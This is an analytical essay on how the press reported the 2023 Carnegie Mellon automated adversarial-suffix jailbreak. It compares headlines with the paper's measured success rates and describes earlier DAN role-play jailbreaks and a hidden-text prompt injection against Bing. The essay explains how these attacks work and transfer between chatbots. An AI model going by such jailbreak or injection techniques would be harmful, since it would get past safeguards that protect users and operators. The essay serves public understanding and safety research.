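# How the press reported the 2023 automated chatbot jailbreak and what it said about AI guardrails

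## Chatbot guardrails and jailbreaks in the news before July 2023

On 27 July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published an automated method for finding strings of text that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, made leading chatbots comply with it. Cade Metz (2023) reported the work in The New York Times that day. Within days, other outlets said that the safety measures on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were easy to break and perhaps impossible to fix. The coverage is worth examining because it presented a technical claim about a whole industry to the general public, and because anyone can now check that claim against the paper and three years of later results.

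### Safety training, filters and "guardrails"

A chatbot runs on a language model, software trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Much of that text comes from the internet, so the model learns slurs, conspiracy theories and instructions for crimes along with grammar and geography. After this training alone, the model has no particular tendency to refuse anything and continues whatever text the user supplies.

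Developers therefore train the model a second time. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Roughly, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from the rankings to predict how a person would score any answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot step by step to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. If the raters rank a polite refusal above a set of burglary instructions, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Safety training means any further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, by this method or another.

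Such training changes what the model is likely to write but does not reliably remove what it learned earlier. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder, said in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) that many AI safeguards feel "a little tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous ...".

A filter is software separate from the model. It checks requests before the model receives them, or answers before the user sees them, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. An operator who learns of a particular attack can add it to the filter without changing the model, so a company may block that attack quickly while the model's underlying weakness remains.

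Journalists used the word "guardrails" for everything that stops a chatbot from giving forbidden answers: training, filters and the monitoring of users' accounts. Grouping them was practical, because a refusal looks much the same to the user whichever part produced it, and OpenAI, as The Washington Post noted, tended not to discuss how it dealt with specific loopholes. But the prospects of a repair depend heavily on which part failed, and a reader who learns only that "the guardrails" failed does not know which one it was.

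### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a chatbot to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, supplied a harmless example to Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried. He wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of the American college basketball tournament, and it would not. With a jailbreak prompt he coaxed a forecast out of it: Gonzaga University. (Gonzaga did not win.)

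In a prompt injection, text from a third party, such as a web page, makes an AI application act against its user or operator. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, added a line of white text, invisible to human visitors, to his online biography, asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, the system later generated a biography saying that he had unfortunately won no awards for his work with cows.

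Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection in September 2022, describes it in *Prompt injection* as an attack on applications built on language models, not on the models themselves. The application combines its own instructions with text from another source, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak but would be the victim in the cow case, if there was one. Training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped there, because the word "cow" is harmless. Reporters confused prompt injection with jailbreaking both before and after July 2023, and Willison (2024) was still complaining about it in March 2024.

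### What media researchers mean by a frame

Two reporters can have the same facts and leave readers with different ideas of what happened. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, gave the standard account of how this works in *Framing* (1993). He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain reading of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

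For a news report on chatbots, these become four questions: what is the problem, what causes it, who is to blame, and what should anyone do? Not every report answers all four, and a missing answer is often informative. Entman gives omission as much weight as inclusion, and illustrates its effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72 percent preferred the first programme to a gamble with the same expected result when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but 22 percent did when told that 400 would die under it.

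A frame that a researcher finds in a text may have no effect on readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. A reporter can also follow all the rules of objectivity, quoting each side, and still produce a story with one dominant frame, because an inattentive reader would not notice a second interpretation in a few scattered facts that point the other way. This matters for reports in which a company spokesman's sentence appears near the end.

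### Racism, role play and DAN

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, the New Statesman published *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem* (Vock, 2022), which attributed the problem to the racist data behind the model. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, collects eleven similar press reports in its entry *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. The entry dates the incident to the day of ChatGPT's release.

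DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was the jailbreak that made the subject famous. In December 2022 a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, posted on Reddit a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. In character, it answered questions it would otherwise have refused. Within days, The Washington Post reported, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected OpenAI had blocked it, reworded it until it worked again, and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, from early February 2023, worked by adding a game in which the character lost points for each refusal and would "cease to exist" at zero, although the threat was empty.

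That version brought in the mainstream press, whose coverage was lurid. The headline on Newsio's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) ended with the words "or die", and the story described users tapping into the chatbot's "dark side". Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained more soberly to The Washington Post that the model was producing the most plausible continuation of a text containing a death threat, such as acting afraid and complying. The product's ability to follow any instruction was a selling point, but it also left the product open to prompts like this.

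By then the back-and-forth between users and OpenAI was already a standard part of the coverage. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* compared it to an arms race. The reporters tried DAN, met a refusal, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently added more filters. But ChatGPT had refused in a full sentence that mentioned DAN by name, which looks more like a result of safety training than of a filter, though nobody outside OpenAI could be sure.

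The DAN stories are fairly similar on Entman's four questions. The problem is offensive speech, and the cause is mischievous users manipulating a pliable model. Blame is light and spread around. The remedy is the next patch, although Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Vice that safety measures applied after the fact are "inherently limited", and that choosing cleaner training data from the start would cost far more.

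The jailbreakers, by contrast, saw the restrictions as the problem. Walker wanted to show that the restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict". The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked what he saw as ChatGPT's built-in political bias. Vice printed his view and then argued against it, pointing out that the restrictions existed to keep the model from promoting hate speech and conspiracy theories.

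More serious publications were harsher in the same months. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, argued that ChatGPT had created an illusion that toxic output was coming under control, and predicted that an ethical "guardrail" would take years to perfect. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, got bigoted material out of ChatGPT several times, even after it had told them in a recorded interview that it would never produce such material again. They thought the ease of doing this should be "a bit of a red flag for OpenAI".

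### From pastime to security problem

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* introduced readers to Alex Albert, who wrote jailbreaks. A month later the Bloomberg story portrayed him more as a gamer than a hacker, a 22-year-old student who saw each refusal as a puzzle. When a prompt works, he told Rachel Metz, "it's kind of like a video game — like you just unlocked that next level". He ran a website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could post prompts and vote on how well they worked.

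Outlets that ran the Bloomberg text framed it differently in their headlines. Fortune's headline, on 8 April, kept the video game reference and added "despite real-world dangers". Two days later the South African site TechCentral ran the story as *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023), without mentioning the dangers in the headline.

The story was more balanced than either headline. A researcher at the non-profit Data & Society said the jailbreakers belonged to a tradition of playful tinkering that goes back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s, but added that others could use the same tricks less playfully. OpenAI said it learned from such attempts but would warn, suspend or ban people who kept making them. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering a programme to pay people for finding weak spots. Rachel Metz also reported that a jailbreak that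 works on one system may not work on another. A role-play prompt that had worked on ChatGPT's original model worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Riedl expected "sort of a race", with old jailbreaks ceasing to work as new ones appeared.

MIT Technology Review took a much darker view the same month. It treated the problem as one of security and blamed technology companies for rushing to build flawed models into products that read web pages and email. Narayanan said he was surprised that the companies were taking "a whack-a-mole approach" to the weaknesses and thought they should do far more research in advance. The magazine said in its opening paragraph that there was "no known fix" for the problem.

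The July coverage would make that claim famous. In April, the article's opening paragraph applied it to the misuse of language models in general. The article then covered jailbreaks, hidden instructions on web pages, and the deliberate corruption of training data, and closed with Willison's remark that there were no good fixes. The magazine introduced him as someone who had studied prompt injection, which suggests that he mainly had that in mind. The wording on jailbreaks alone was milder and more exact. OpenAI was adding known jailbreaks to its training data and using other chatbots to look for new ones, but "for every fix, a new jailbreaking prompt pops up".

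So there were fixes for specific jailbreaks but no general fix. Cade Metz reported nearly the same thing in July, when the researchers told him that companies could block the strings they had found but that nobody knew how to stop all attacks of this kind.

### What was left to be news in July

By the end of July 2023, the press had been reporting for eight months that chatbot guardrails were weak and that fixing them one flaw at a time was futile. Cade Metz acknowledged deep in his report that people had "for months" been getting past the guardrails with clever prompts, and he wrote that the researchers had now done it "in a more automated way".

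The first new element of the July 2023 jailbreak was automation. Earlier jailbreaks had depended on "human ingenuity", a phrase that Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* took from the researchers. A person had to think up a character or a story, try it, and try again when it failed. Some automation already existed. Leyla Hujer, co-founder of the safety firm Preamble, found the usual trial and error "kind of tedious", and Tech Monitor described how her company set language models against each other to speed it up. But Preamble worked with OpenAI on defence, whereas the July method let outsiders generate attack strings by calculation, in quantity and without storytelling.

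The other element was transfer, which is when an attack works on a model other than those it was built on. This also had some precedent. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* had reported a security firm's claim that one hand-written prompt worked on every chatbot the firm tried. But most readers of the spring coverage would have learned from Bloomberg that jailbreaks tend to fail when moved from one chatbot to another.

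The Post, Vice and Bloomberg stories also lacked measurements. Their evidence consisted of screenshots, a reporter's own attempts and the word of the people who wrote the prompts. That is enough to show that a jailbreak can work, but not how often, on which requests or on which model. A paper with success rates could answer some of those questions, provided reporters reported the rates.

Some of the DAN writers told Business Insider that the argument over guardrails might soon be obsolete, because freely available open-source imitations of ChatGPT would come without restrictions. The Carnegie Mellon team later used open-source models to build attacks that also worked on closed ones.

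## What the researchers measured and what they told the public

Reporters who covered the July 2023 jailbreak could draw on a long technical paper and a short companion website, both titled *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues. The paper mostly reports measurements, which vary widely from one chatbot to the next. The website gives no success rates, but it warns that chatbot makers may never be able to fix the problem completely.

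The first version of the paper, dated 27 July 2023, had four authors: Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon, and Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind joined as authors in December. Reporters in July had only the first version, and the figures below come from it.

The paper calls the added string an adversarial suffix. A program changes the string piece by piece, keeping changes that make an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The researchers then paste the resulting string into commercial chatbots. In their slides, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues call the attack on the open model step 1 and the pasting step 2, and add that "there is no Step 3".

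In the paper's title, "universal" means that one suffix works on many different requests, so an attacker does not need a new one each time. Neither "universal" nor "transferable" means that the suffix works on every chatbot.

### What counted as a success

The team needed a large set of requests that most chatbots would refuse. It wrote some examples and had a language model without safety training generate more in the same style, which produced 500 requests on subjects such as identity theft, hacking and violence. The authors said they did not want to open a debate about what chatbots should refuse.

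An attack counted as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at carrying out the request. Sometimes a person had to judge whether the model had actually refused or evaded the request. The model's instructions did not have to be correct, and the researchers acknowledged that models differed in their ability to give correct ones.

The paper's screenshots show examples of such answers, each responding to a request for a step-by-step plan to destroy humanity. ChatGPT gives a long list of scenarios that resemble film plots, including nuclear attacks and hacked banks. Bard lists three items, then switches to a plan to help humanity that recommends investing in education. The safety training failed, because the chatbots should have refused, but the answers were of little practical use.

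In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) got GPT-3.5 to write a guide to hotwiring a car in front of an audience, and told them he had no idea whether the guide was correct.

### Results on the open-weight models

The attack worked best on the models whose weights the researchers could access. They used 25 requests to build a separate suffix for each of two models, then tested each suffix on 100 new requests. The suffix for Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, got it to comply with 98 of them, and the suffix for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's new open-weight model, succeeded on 84.

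An older automated method called AutoPrompt, which the team ran for comparison, also succeeded 98 times on Vicuna but only 35 times on Llama 2. The new program was much better on the harder model, but automated attacks of this kind already existed, and the researchers described their method as slight modifications of known techniques. They suspected that earlier researchers had made less progress because they were mostly trying to fool simpler software, such as programs that sort text into categories, where a string of gibberish would prove little.

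Kolter said in December that it was "not that surprising" for an attack to work on a model when the attacker has all its parameters. The surprise was that the attack transferred to other models, which the team discovered more or less by accident. According to Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the researchers had already broken Meta's chatbot and were discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and it worked. Fredrikson said they had never planned to break commercial chatbots.

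### The test on five commercial models

For the formal test, the team built three short suffixes, two using Vicuna models of two sizes and the third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight family. A fourth suffix joined the three short ones. The researchers then tried 388 forbidden requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic, and PaLM 2, the Google model behind Bard.

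The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of the 388 requests with which each model complied.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

For each model, the middle row gives the highest rate that any single short suffix reached. A suffix built on Vicuna alone did best on GPT-4, while the one built on both Vicuna and Guanaco did best on the other four models. An attacker who had to pick one suffix in advance for all five would have done slightly worse than the row shows.

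The bottom row is an ensemble result: a request counts as broken if any of the four suffixes worked on it.

Out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 answers eight without an attack and 34 or 35 when a user adds the best short suffix to each one. If the user tries the other suffixes whenever one fails, GPT-4 answers about 47.

Without an attack, the same person gets no answers from Claude 2. The best short suffix produces about two answers per 100 requests, and trying all four suffixes still produces about two. In the real test, the rate was 2.1 percent, or eight of 388 requests.

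The best row to report depends on the reader. A company worried about determined attackers needs the ensemble figure, because trying four strings takes about a minute and costs almost nothing. A newspaper reader who hears that researchers found "a string" that breaks ChatGPT will imagine one string that usually works, so the middle row is closer for that reader. Ideally a report would give both figures, or at least mention that the higher one allows four attempts.

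Used on its own, the long suffix worked on 79.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, far more than any short suffix. On GPT-4 it worked on only 24.2 percent, less than the best short suffix, because the model often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

GPT-4 complied with 8 percent of the requests without any attack, so the attack did not account for all of its 46.9 percent. The team also tried a trick that anybody could type, asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. This raised GPT-4 to 13.1 percent and GPT-3.5 to 5.7 percent, but did not work on Claude or PaLM 2. The computed suffixes were clearly much more effective, though on GPT-4 they fell far short of the near-certain success they had on Vicuna.

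A reporter could easily miss the differences in success rates, because the paper's abstract gives no rates for the commercial models. In it, the researchers correctly report that the attack produced objectionable content from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The university's press release also names the chatbots and mentions "a high success rate" without giving a figure. Anyone who read only the abstract and the press release would reasonably conclude that the leading chatbots were about equally easy to break. The idea that all of them had failed appeared in the researchers' own publicity before it appeared in any headline.

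### The caveats in the paper

The PaLM 2 column is not strictly comparable with the others. The researchers set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the same answer every time, and judged that answer. They left PaLM 2 on its usual, more random settings, because these produced harmful answers more often, and counted a success if any of eight answers to a request was harmful. If they applied the same rule in the ensemble, PaLM 2 had up to 32 chances to give a harmful answer to each request, while GPT-4 had four. The gap between PaLM 2's 66.0 percent and GPT-4's 46.9 percent therefore doesn't show that Google's model was weaker than OpenAI's.

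The best-known picture in the paper has a similar problem. It shows ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and Llama 2 side by side, all complying with a forbidden request. Claude 2 complied only after a person had manually primed it with a word game that replaced key terms in the request. The authors explained this in the text, but without that explanation, Claude 2 looks as vulnerable as the other three, even though it resisted the automated attack about 98 times in 100.

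People helped with other results too. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. It is alarming that so little time was enough. But some of the paper's most striking results needed human ingenuity as well as calculation, even though its selling point was that it had replaced one with the other.

Newer models resisted the attacks better, a trend the authors discussed even though it did not suit their argument very well. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 did much better than Claude Instant, the older Claude model they tested. Perhaps safety training was improving.

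The researchers thought these numbers might be misleading. Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was in some sense a copy of it. Research on image recognition had already found that attacks transfer better from a copy to its original than between unrelated models. GPT-3.5 may therefore have looked weak because the team had developed its attacks on a very similar model, and the other models might look just as weak if attackers used copies of them. The researchers proposed building such copies, which would be a fair test, but their explanation was still a guess in July 2023.

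The guess explains GPT-3.5 better than it explains PaLM 2 or the older Claude, on which the jailbreak also worked fairly often. By December Kolter had come to a similar view, saying that the link with ChatGPT could not account for the results on other companies' models. He said the most likely cause was that all these models learn from much the same text, but that "we actually don't know". He also thought Anthropic had done something to protect Claude 2 and had since extended it to Claude 1, although his team could still break the model with some manual work.

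It was also unclear which guardrail the team had tested. The researchers noticed what seemed to be a filter on incoming requests in Claude's chat interface, which did not apply to developers who connected to Claude through their own software. They thought the filter might have lowered their success rate, but did not report separate figures with and without it. The OpenAI examples on the project site came from the developer version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers warned on the site that the public ChatGPT page might behave slightly differently. The table is therefore mainly evidence about safety training, and much weaker evidence about everything the press meant by guardrails.

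### Two sets of figures

The paper also gives conflicting success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the table, the ensemble attack succeeded on 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent to GPT-4, but the text introducing the results gives 87.9 and 53.6 percent. The figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 are the same in both places. The paper does not explain the difference, which may well be left over from an earlier draft.

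The difference hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it determines whether the attack worked more or less than half the time, which people tend to remember. The prose is also the worse source to copy from, because it presents its numbers as plain transfer rates and does not mention there that several suffixes were tried on each request.

Both sets of figures circulated. An update to Schneier on Security's blog post of 31 July, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), gives 87.9 and 53.6 percent. (The post also calls the jailbreak a prompt injection, a common mistake.) Wang and his co-authors used the table's figures in their slides, rounded to 47 percent for GPT-4. An outlet that printed either number had copied the paper correctly, even where reports disagree.

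### "Unclear" whether anyone can fix it

The website reached more people than the table did, and its most quotable sentence was that it is "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched by LLM providers". Somebody has edited the site since, as its list of six authors shows, but the sentence was there on the first day, when Simon Willison's Weblog quoted it in *27th July 2023* (2023).

The authors worded this carefully. They wrote only about a full repair, which leaves room for partial ones, and said the answer was unclear. They then went a little further, writing that the nature of deep learning might make such threats inevitable. Deep learning is the whole family of methods behind modern AI, so this is a very large possibility to raise on the evidence of four suffixes, though they presented it only as a possibility.

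The researchers were blunter in conversation. Kolter told Metz of The New York Times that "there is no obvious solution". Fredrikson said in the university's release that "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening", and that the next step was to work out how to fix the models. In one slide, Wang asked how to fix the problem and answered "I don't know".

The researchers said that nobody had a fix in July 2023. None of them said that a fix was impossible, which would be a much harder claim to defend. "No known fix" and "no fix" differ by only one word, so it is easy to see how the shorter version spread. Later results bear on whether the longer one remained true.

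The main reason for pessimism was the history of attacks on image recognition programs. Researchers had known since about 2013 that very small changes to a photograph, often invisible to a person, can make a program mistake one object for another. Fredrikson had worked on such attacks in 2020. After ten years of trying, researchers had not found a reliable defence, and the most effective defences often made the programs less accurate on ordinary pictures. The comparison between these attacks and the chatbot jailbreak appeared on the website, in the press release and in Wang's slides, and Metz included it in his report.

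The comparison with attacks on image systems is reasonable. The chatbot attacks use the same kind of calculation, and the researchers who made them had spent years watching defences for images fail. If chatbot defences failed in the same way, companies would keep blocking individual suffixes without ever blocking them all.

An altered photograph looks normal, however, whereas most of these suffixes look like random typing, which a filter could try to detect. The researchers anticipated this defence and wrote that similar detectors for images had "universally failed", because attackers learned to fool the detector along with the program behind it. They also pointed out that attackers have more freedom with text. An altered photograph has to look the same as the original, but someone attacking a chatbot can add any text to a forbidden request, since no addition should make the model answer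 it.

The paper ends with questions that the website leaves out. The most successful defence for image models, adversarial training, consists of attacking a model during its training and teaching it the right response each time. The researchers did not know whether this would work for chatbots, whether the chatbots would remain as capable afterwards, or whether more of the ordinary safety training might solve part of the problem. The paper is less gloomy than the website because it raises approaches that nobody had properly tried yet.

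The other phrase that caught on was "virtually unlimited", the website's description of how many attacks the method could create. This is a fair description of the quantity, because blocking one suffix doesn't block the next and the program can keep producing them. But it doesn't describe how often each suffix works, and on Claude 2, trying four suffixes succeeded hardly more often than trying one.

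### A small harm for now

In July 2023, the researchers did not claim that their suffixes were dangerous. They wrote on the website that people had already spread many hand-written jailbreaks, so the added harm from publishing theirs was "relatively small for the time being". Fredrikson said in the press release that the direct harm from making a chatbot produce toxic text "may not be especially severe". According to the slides, having a chatbot say mean things to you isn't that harmful.

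The researchers were concerned about what would come next, because companies were starting to connect language models to software that reads web pages, sends messages and takes actions with nobody watching. If a string of text can override a model's training, somebody could hijack such a system, and the harm would no longer be limited to the text it produced.

In December, Kolter admitted that if ChatGPT gives somebody a hotwiring guide that probably doesn't work, "it's just not that big a deal". He saw the danger in larger systems that process text from strangers, because an attacker can hide a computed string in that text too. He was describing prompt injection, which he clearly distinguished from a jailbreak.

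This argument was subtle and hard to illustrate because hijacked software agents were still mostly a future risk. The website did, however, include a bomb tutorial. The researchers said they had chosen examples vague or indirect enough to do little harm, but a request for bomb-making instructions looks dangerous in a newspaper. So the press had a frightening example of the kind of harm the researchers considered minor, and no example of the kind that worried them.

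### What the team disclosed, published and held back

According to Metz, the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier in the same week that they published the paper. It came out on a Thursday, so the companies had enough time to block particular strings but not to retrain a model.

The researchers then published the paper, the code, the test requests and some working suffixes. Metz reported that they held other suffixes back to limit misuse. In one passage of the paper, the authors say that they avoid quoting complete prompts, but screenshots in the appendix show complete ones.

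The researchers defended publication by saying that the technique was simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any dedicated team would have found it. They also wanted people to know about the weakness before companies built more on top of the models. I think the first argument is the stronger of the two, because the method added little to the earlier AutoPrompt. The researchers said they expected the published strings to stop working soon.

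Willison tried one of the strings on ChatGPT on 27 July, and it worked as described. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, later reported that the same string no longer worked on ChatGPT or Bard, and credited the researchers' disclosure. But in December, Kolter used a suffix on stage that closely matches another string in the paper's appendix. He said it worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time, more than four months after OpenAI had heard about the attack.

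### The Center for AI Safety's version

The strongest wording came from Wang's employer, the Center for AI Safety. In August its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, which required no technical background, said that safety controls were "almost useless" against the new attack and that the suffixes "cause any model's safety controls to fail". The measurements do not support this. Under attack, Claude 2 refused about 98% of requests and GPT-4 refused more than half.

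The newsletter was more useful on disclosure, adding Meta to the list of companies that had seen the results in advance and saying that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". It also gave practical advice, which the paper mostly did not. It said governments and businesses should reconsider how far they trust AI systems and might keep them out of some critical areas.

The newsletter also blamed Meta. It called the attack "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model" and criticised the company for letting anyone download Llama 2. The website blames nobody and traces the weakness to the way these models work. In a 31 July post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier had worried that people would use the research as an argument against open source. He called that argument terrible because researchers learn to protect closed models by studying open ones.

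Llama 2 was the wrong model to blame for the commercial results. The team did attack it successfully, but the suffixes tested on GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 were developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, which other developers had adapted from Meta's first LLaMA model. The first LLaMA had been circulating since it leaked earlier in the year, and it would still have been available if Meta had never released Llama 2.

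## The New York Times report of 27 July 2023

The New York Times published Cade Metz's article online on Thursday 27 July 2023, the day the researchers published their paper, and in its print business section on Friday. In 31 short paragraphs, Metz quotes two of the paper's four authors, representatives of three companies and two outside experts. The online version has photographs of all four authors, so he probably started on the story before the paper came out and had time to read more than the abstract.

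### "Anyone" and "any of the leading chatbots"

Metz begins by saying that companies spend months adding guardrails, then reports "a way to easily poke holes" in them. He makes his biggest claims in the third paragraph, where he writes that the researchers showed how "anyone" could use "any of the leading chatbots" to generate "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information".

Metz vouches for the claim here by writing that the researchers "showed" it. Verbs such as "say" or "warn" would have attributed it to them without endorsing it, and he uses verbs of that kind elsewhere in the article.

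The word "anyone" is fair if it means using a string that somebody else has found, since pasting it after a request, as Willison did that day, takes no technical skill.

Making a new string is harder, because it takes programming, an open-weight model and a good deal of computing power. Zou and colleagues thanked the Center for AI Safety for supplying the resources behind many of their experiments. Their own phrase, "any dedicated team", covers a much smaller group than Metz's "anyone". The best support for his word is a fact he left out, that the researchers had released their code, so a capable programmer could start producing strings without working out the method first.

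The phrase "any of the leading chatbots" is harder to defend, because the ensemble attack usually worked on GPT-3.5 and hardly ever on Claude 2. The researchers had encouraged the mistake by writing under their first figure that the attack "consistently circumvents" the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. But Zou and colleagues also noted in the abstract that the attack transferred much better to OpenAI's models, and in the introduction they described the success rate for Claude as "substantially lower", so a reporter could have found the difference without studying the table.

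Metz gives no success rate for any model, and the caption under the main online photograph widens the claim to "all major" chatbot platforms. One sentence saying that the newest Claude nearly always refused would have taken little space and raised an obvious question for Anthropic about what it had done differently.

The phrase "nearly unlimited" seems to come from the project website, where Zou and colleagues wrote of a "virtually unlimited number of such attacks". The newspaper applied it to harmful information instead. Any jailbreak that keeps working, including DAN, can produce unlimited harmful information, because a chatbot will go on writing as long as somebody keeps asking. The newspaper's version therefore sounds bigger, but readers learn less from it about what was new. Metz gave the correct version ten paragraphs later, quoting Kolter's remark that "you can create as many of these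 attacks as you want".

### Open source before the attack itself

Metz also writes that the research underscored concern that chatbots could "flood the internet" with false and dangerous information, and that it showed how disagreements among AI companies were making the technology's environment "increasingly unpredictable".

The researchers measured how often models complied with forbidden requests, not how much false information people would spread with the answers, and they did not study disagreements among companies. One of them, Fredrikson, did give some support to the worry about disinformation when he told Metz that people could use simulated conversation to make others believe disinformation. The point about companies seems to be Metz's own, and it leads into the argument over Meta's decision to let anyone use its models.

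Metz covers the argument over Meta's open-source decision even-handedly in three paragraphs, reporting the criticism, Meta's defence and the complaint that tight control stifles competition. But these paragraphs come before he explains the attack, so readers will probably take Meta's decision for the main cause. He also defines open source as the release of computer code, although the attackers needed the models' internal parameters.

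### The bomb tutorial

Metz does not describe the attack until the ninth paragraph, where the example is a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. He explains that a chatbot would decline this request, but if a lengthy suffix were added, it would "instantly provide a detailed tutorial".

This passage refers to the open-source systems in the sentence before it, and it is nearly right about them, since the suffixes worked on most requests to Vicuna and Llama 2. Metz doesn't turn to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude until two paragraphs later, where he writes that the method "could also bypass" their guardrails, which is also accurate. Few readers will have kept the two groups apart. Someone who has used ChatGPT but never heard of Vicuna will picture ChatGPT providing the tutorial every time.

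"Detailed" also suggests that the instructions would work, which the researchers' test did not require.

### What companies could and could not fix

Metz is careful about the prospects of a fix. He says that companies could block individual strings. He writes twice that there is "no known way" of preventing all such attacks, attributing the claim to the researchers both times, and he never writes that a fix is impossible.

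The reporter's one imprecise statement on the subject is that experts have spent nearly a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition "without success". Zou and colleagues wrote that defences do exist, but that developers almost never use them, partly because they are slow and usually protect against only a narrow kind of attack.

Metz mentions the withheld suffixes and the earlier hand-written jailbreaks only in the last six paragraphs, though both make the story less alarming. He opens by saying that there is "now" a way to poke holes in the guardrails, and a reader who stopped halfway would not learn that there had been earlier ways.

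He printed one suffix in full. The researchers had already published it, so this added little risk. The newspaper's version lacks a spelling mistake that was in the one Willison had tried, and it has a dash in place of two hyphens. Perhaps a copy editor or the typesetting software had tidied it up. The search program picks exact characters, so the tidied string may not have worked as well.

In December, Kolter said he thought the companies had only blocked the exact string "that appeared in the article about this", probably because they kept receiving it. Some readers therefore seem to have tried the string. Kolter didn't name the article. If he meant Metz's report, it may have led the companies to block the string, which was the only kind of repair Metz had said was possible.

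### The replies from three companies

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, told Metz that the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said her company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said the company had built important guardrails into Bard, "like the ones posited by this research", and would keep improving them.

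None of the three disputed the result, and none said what their company had blocked or whether it expected to find a general defence. Metz quotes Lawal's statement without comment, but it is hard to make sense of because the researchers had described a way to get past guardrails and had proposed hardly any of their own.

Anthropic's newest model had resisted the automated attack far better than its rivals, but Sellitto takes no credit for this in the statement Metz quotes. Anthropic may not have wanted to boast about a model that the researchers had still broken with some manual work, or Metz may have left that part out. Either way, the article makes three companies with very different results appear to be in the same position.

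Metz does not list Meta among the companies that had advance notice, although Zou and colleagues had also notified it. He reports Meta's views only on the benefits of open source.

### Two outside experts

Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the paper "a game changer". Metz paraphrased him as saying that it could force the whole industry to rethink how it built guardrails, and that governments might legislate if people kept discovering weaknesses like this. The article doesn't mention legislation anywhere else.

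Metz also identifies Jha as a Google researcher, which readers need to know because Google made one of the chatbots. If anything, the affiliation makes the remark more credible, since somebody who works for Google has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in Bard. Metz does not mention that Jha had worked with Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors. The two wrote a 2016 study of attacks on deep learning with four other people, and the paper by Zou and colleagues cites it. Jha was therefore less independent than he appears in the article, although specialists in a small field often collaborate and a joint paper from seven years earlier does not make his judgement wrong.

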